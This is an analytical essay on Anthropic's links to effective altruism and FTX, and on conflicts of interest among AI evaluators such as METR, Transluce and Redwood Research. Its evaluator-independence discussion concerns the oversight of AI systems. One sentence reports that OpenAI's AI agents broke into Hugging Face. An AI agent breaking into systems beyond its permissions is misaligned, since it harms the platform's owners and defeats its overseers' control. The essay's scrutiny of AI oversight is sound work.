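Strom is a columnist who says he would rather leave investigative research to others, but his argument can be made more strongly than the headline suggests. Bankman-Fried asked Washington to regulate crypto while he ran one of the largest exchanges, and his reputation for public spirit helped people trust him. Anthropic asks Washington to regulate AI and has a similar reputation. The nonprofits that agree with it often share its donors and former colleagues, so ten supportive groups may represent far fewer than ten independent opinions. When the company's leaders are coy about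 these connections, officials have good reason to check them.

The funding record supports the "financial" half of the headline, at least for 2022. Bankman-Fried supplied 71% of the first $704 million, and Strom is right that much of Anthropic's original funding came through the round Bankman-Fried led. But he had no vote or board seat, and the estate had sold all his shares more than a year before Sacks began his attacks in October 2025. Nobody from FTX could set Anthropic's policy on regulation, and the investment is not evidence that Anthropic took part in the fraud.

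The "spiritual" half is even less accurate. Amodei and Bankman-Fried drew on the same movement, but Amodei didn't get his ideas from his investor. He was following GiveWell when Bankman-Fried was a teenager, and he co-wrote a paper at Google about how AI systems might behave badly before he joined OpenAI in 2016. Bankman-Fried didn't found Alameda, which preceded FTX, until 2017.

The comparison of their lobbying is harder to dismiss, because a sincere company can still want rules that hurt its competitors. But SB 53 does not fit the critics' argument well. It applies to AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it spares the small start-ups that a company seeking a monopoly would most want to burden. The law could still favour a company that already does most of what it requires.

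Anthropic's later proposals fit the theory even less well. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the company's leaked draft of a federal bill that would have overridden much state law, a strange proposal if the plan was to regulate AI through California. Mowshowitz, who worries about AI risk himself, doubted that the bill was better than passing nothing, so members of Strom's "clan" evidently disagree in public.

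Anthropic has answered the charge about regulation several times but has said much less about the comparison with Bankman-Fried. Its main reply to that comparison is still Amodei's account of the red flags and the non-voting shares. This deals reasonably well with the concern about money but doesn't help with the complaint about candour, on which the critics on the right and burner2 largely agree.

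### The complaint that Anthropic has left its allies behind

Nine days after the listing, Nolan reported that prominent AI safety researchers now see Anthropic as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

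More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems with little human involvement. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, was a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. These critics belong to the AI safety community, though not necessarily to effective altruism. They object to what Anthropic is building, and presumably would whether or not its leaders called themselves effective altruists.

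Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-minded culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and still wanted a "race to the top on safety". Dario Amodei had said at the Nasdaq that an obsession with safety had been in the company's "DNA from the start", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

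Other critics saw the same listing as a victory for effective altruism. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that the listing enriched many employees who are effective altruists, are "hiding in plain sight", or are at least curious about the movement.

Both complaints can be true. Many people at Anthropic still hold the movement's beliefs, and some now have a lot of money to spend in support of them. The company has also moved quickly to develop a technology that many effective altruists want to slow down. The Anthropic employee on the forum pointed out in 2025 that much of the strongest opposition to the company comes from people connected with effective altruism. Political critics who treat the movement as a single bloc overlook this opposition.

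### Did the FTX link do any damage?

No customer, job candidate or investor is publicly known to have turned Anthropic down because of FTX. Such people rarely announce their reasons, so a few may have done so, but there is no sign in the company's results that many did.

Investors had the best opportunity to show concern, because they put in new money while the scandal was fresh. Google, Salesforce and Zoom took part in the Series C that Anthropic announced in May 2023, according to The Block's *FTX hits brakes on sale of $500 million stake in AI firm* (2023). By the following month, Semafor put Anthropic's valuation at $4.6 billion, about a quarter more than Bankman-Fried's purchase had implied. The AI boom could have hidden a small discount for the association, but not a large one. The public offering in 2026 raised $81.3 billion, more than 160 times what Bankman-Fried had paid for his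 stake.

Customers don't seem to have minded either. The annualised revenue Amodei reported to Big Technology rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025, the month of the *Wired* article, to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Customers presumably care more about how well Anthropic's models write code than about who invested in the company three years earlier.

Anthropic's connection with effective altruism has probably helped its recruitment on balance, since many of its staff came from the movement. The company grew from about 40 people in 2022 to more than 5,000, and the best-known recent resignation, Coxon's, was about safety. The employee who replied to burner2 thought the movement's overall effect on Anthropic had been substantially positive.

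Officials are the only group that did real harm to Anthropic while naming effective altruism. The Pentagon made an agreement with OpenAI for classified work, apparently in place of Claude. But Hegseth had a concrete disagreement with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons, which would have existed whoever the early investors were. He used the movement's name as an insult, which his audience would recognise partly because of Bankman-Fried. There is no good evidence that Anthropic's ties to the movement changed the Pentagon's decision.

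## Where the early investors' gains go

FTX's bankruptcy managers had to sell its Anthropic shares, but the other early investors with ties to effective altruism did not have to sell theirs. Some of those investors also fund AI safety work. In September 2026, critics argued that groups that depend on such donors gain when Anthropic does, and so can't judge it independently.

### Moskovitz and Tuna's shares

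Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, said they did this to avoid profiting personally from selling the stock, according to the *New York Times* article that Jacobine quotes. Levine declined to name the nonprofit. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put the stake at $500 million and reported that the nonprofit would reinvest the returns.

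The critic Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), says the stock went to the Good Ventures Foundation and makes up most of its portfolio. Good Ventures would be the natural choice, since the couple already give through it, but Levine's refusal leaves this unconfirmed. American private foundations list their shareholdings on public tax returns, so Good Ventures' 2025 return should show the stock if the foundation has it.

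Bass also gives the stake's value as $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. The first figure matches Fortune's. The second is probably too high for that date. Anthropic's funding round of March 2025 valued the company at $61.5 billion, so a $500 million stake was about 0.8% of it. By May 2026 the valuation was $965 billion, and

$500 million × (965 ÷ 61.5) = $7.8 billion

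That is close to Bass's number, but the calculation assumes that Anthropic issued no new shares in between. In fact, it raised tens of billions of dollars by selling new shares.

The share count gives a safer range. Anthropic had about 568 million shares in January 2024 and 1.64 billion in May 2026, before the stock split. The count in early 2025 was between those figures, so 0.8% of the company was between 4.6 million and 13.3 million shares. Those shares were worth $2.7 billion to $7.8 billion at the May 2026 price, and $4.5 billion to $12.9 billion at the first-day close in November. This is consistent with the *Times*, which says only that the stake would be worth "billions". If the couple bought all these shares in the Series A, they paid between $12 million and $34 million.

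### Tallinn and Polaris Ventures

The holdings of Jaan Tallinn and Polaris Ventures (formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research) are not public, and either investor may have sold some shares before the listing. Each $1 million they invested in the Series A and kept there would have been worth about $378 million at the first-day close, and each $1 million in the Series B about $87 million.

Tallinn says his policy is to spend the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him and other donors to make. Polaris has not announced a specific plan for its Anthropic shares.

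### The charge against METR

That September, Dario Amodei had proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, and named METR as an example. METR is a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems to see whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. By mid-October, a METR team had started work inside Anthropic.

Bass posted his argument on 14 September. He says that Good Ventures pays for most of the AI safety world, including the organisations that fund METR, and that its wealth now depends on Anthropic's share price. He concludes that METR can't risk saying anything that would hurt Anthropic. He makes the same argument about journalism, citing the Tarbell Center, which supports reporting on AI in *TIME* and other outlets. He says the same money is used to frighten the public about AI and then to supply the inspectors, and he wants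 Congress to investigate.

Two days later, Gyges made a more careful case that relied less on the stock in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges thinks METR, which has about 35 employees, is too small to watch a company that employs thousands, too friendly with Anthropic's staff and too easy to throw out.

### Following the money

Bass writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which is false. METR's funding statement says it has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Before METR adopted the rule on employee donations, its founder, writing in a forum post as elizabethbarnes, was open to gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding.

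METR does accept free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models. Gyges points out that these are worth a lot of money, since selling them is the companies' main business. METR needs access to a model to test it, so some free use is hard to avoid. But it also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, for which it would otherwise have to buy them.

Good Ventures' link to METR is indirect. Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), once funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient among its supporters, though its list ends with "many others". Gyges found that METR had mostly ended its financial ties to Coefficient but had received $10 million, about $290,000 per METR employee, from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient funds. Gyges suspects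 that Coefficient always expected the money to reach METR but admits there is no proof.

Even this grant doesn't complete Bass's chain. Moskovitz was giving away large sums long before anyone could easily sell Anthropic shares, and nobody has shown that the proceeds of those shares paid for the RAND programme. The proceeds could pay for similar grants in future, and people at METR presumably know that.

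People with a stake in Anthropic's success do help to pay for METR, even if Good Ventures doesn't, so Bass may have picked the wrong investor. METR's list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, and Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy. Both men bought shares in Anthropic's Series A. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from Tallinn in the fund's 2025 round, including $428,000 tied to a pledge to match other gifts. METR also thanks "individuals from Jane Street", the trading firm that bought at least $100 million of Anthropic shares from FTX's estate.

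METR also names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute as supporters, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It doesn't publish how much each of them gives, so outsiders can't tell how much losing any one donor would hurt it.

The journalism link is the weakest because Bass's post names no grant to Tarbell and no article that a donor influenced. A common funder could affect which subjects reporters have time to cover, but the outlets' editors still decide what to print.

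### How strong is the incentive?

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, half of it in Anthropic shares. It gives away 5% of its assets each year, including $5 million to an evaluator. The evaluator then publishes a damning report that lowers Anthropic's share price by 10%. The foundation loses $500 million, or 5% of its assets. If it cuts every grant in proportion, the evaluator loses $250,000 a year.

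That is a real incentive, roughly the cost of one employee, but hardly a reason to falsify a report, since an evaluator caught protecting a donor's shares would lose much more. The danger is greater if the funder is angry enough to stop the grant altogether, and greater still if the evaluator has no other large donor.

Another problem with Bass's theory is that no METR report could count against it. He thinks METR has to protect Anthropic's stock, which would favour reassuring reports. He also thinks warnings of catastrophe help Anthropic, because they advertise its models and lead to regulation it can exploit. Either kind of report would then count as evidence of corruption.

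### Other evaluators

Some evaluators have closer financial ties to Anthropic than METR does. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from unrestricted donations by Anthropic employees out of their personal holdings, and another 6% from such donations by OpenAI employees.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the share prices of AI companies. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two groups, one of which, Redwood Research, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy.

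In Redwood's case the incentive is the opposite, because a funder with Anthropic shares might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026, took an investment from Anthropic itself in 2025.

Accenture's position is simpler because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic admitted in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

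| Evaluator | Known financial links to Anthropic or its investors |
|---|---|
| METR | Grants from early investors' philanthropies; $10 million through RAND; free tokens |
| Transluce | 32% of 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees |
| Redwood Research | $36 million grant from Coefficient |
| Accenture | Fees from Anthropic |

Anthropic's founders could greatly increase this giving. The seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the first-day close, 5% of the company was worth about $64 billion, or $77 billion if stock options and awards count as shares. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and much of the money may go to global health or other causes unrelated to AI. But *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism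 Forum, raises the worry that the wealth of Anthropic's own people could become the main source of funding for the groups meant to oversee the company. METR's present rule would keep it from taking the founders' money directly, but the rule would be harder to apply if the money went first to a large foundation that made its own grants.

### What the donors can say in reply

Moskovitz and Tuna's best reply is that they gave the shares away. They can't spend the gains on themselves, which deals with their personal conflict of interest. But the nonprofit still has an interest in the share price, as do the groups hoping for its grants. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has mapped the connections between AI companies, donors and evaluators, expected this reply. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he writes that he is concerned with the structure and how it looks to the public,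 whatever the individuals intended. He asks how people would react if oil companies' owners funded the charities that inspected those companies.

The comparison is a little unfair to Moskovitz, who told the *Times* that he wants Anthropic and its rivals to slow down, since oil investors seldom say that about their own industry. But the refusal to name the nonprofit weakens the couple's case, because grantees and readers can't take the interest into account without knowing which nonprofit is involved.

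Diversification would do more to reduce the conflict of interest. Once the nonprofit is free to sell, it could swap its Anthropic shares for a broad mix of investments, and a bad report on Anthropic would then have little effect on its budget. Tallinn's argument that AI shares pay off just when safety work most needs money is a reason to keep the shares. A donor who follows that reasoning accepts the conflict of interest to keep the hedge.

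Donors can also point to grants to Anthropic's critics. Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. They probably gave much of that money before Anthropic existed, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a critic now. A large new grant to a group that wants Anthropic to stop would be better evidence.

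The last safeguard is a set of rules that keeps donors away from the findings. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses any conflict it can't remove. Even if these rules stop a donor from editing a report, an evaluator can still guess what the donor would like to read.

Most of the published rules concern direct ties between evaluators and AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own the company's shares or depend on it financially. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, and any payment that depends on the findings. It also asks evaluators to disclose potential conflicts. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence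 in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticises the forum's longer standard for letting donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. This gap seems the easiest to close, since evaluators could ask each large donor whether it owns shares in the company under review and publish the answer.

### Friends, jobs and access

Personal ties may be a stronger influence on METR than money. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, was once an unpaid adviser to METR. His page on METR's website discloses that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties to a company would probably have to turn down the audit.

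Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. People in the field answer that it has always been small, and that former laboratory employees know best how to test a model. That is true, and it is also why readers should want to know which evaluators might return to a laboratory. One member of METR's autumn 2026 team at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, which Bak-Coleman learned from METR's own disclosures. He notes that METR could correctly answer "No" on the forum's checklist, because it asks only about simultaneous employment.

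Anthropic can also end METR's work inside the company at any time, and without that access METR would have far less to report. This pressure comes directly from the company under review and would remain even if Moskovitz's stock were given away. The stock's influence would have to pass through a nonprofit, a grantmaker and RAND.

### Has any of this changed a judgement?

A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's incentives. A judge who owns shares in a company should step aside from its case even if she would rule fairly, because nobody else can be sure of that. METR's policy uses a similar test of whether an outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". By that test, critics don't have to prove that METR has distorted a finding, and some of the ties here plainly matter.

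Proving that a tie changed a finding requires different evidence. In medicine, researchers have compared large numbers of drug trials and found that company-funded ones favour the sponsor's product more often. There are too few AI evaluations for such a comparison. Someone could still give the same evidence to evaluators with and without ties to Anthropic's investors, or check whether METR treats similar behaviour more harshly at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Neither Bass nor Gyges offers such a test or identifies a METR conclusion that changed to suit a donor.

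METR's reports from 5 November 2026 are the best evidence so far that it doesn't care only about Anthropic's share price. Anthropic was two weeks from its listing, when bad news could have been very expensive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

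The main finding was still the one Anthropic wanted, and outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and an evaluator's sympathies could matter most in such cases.
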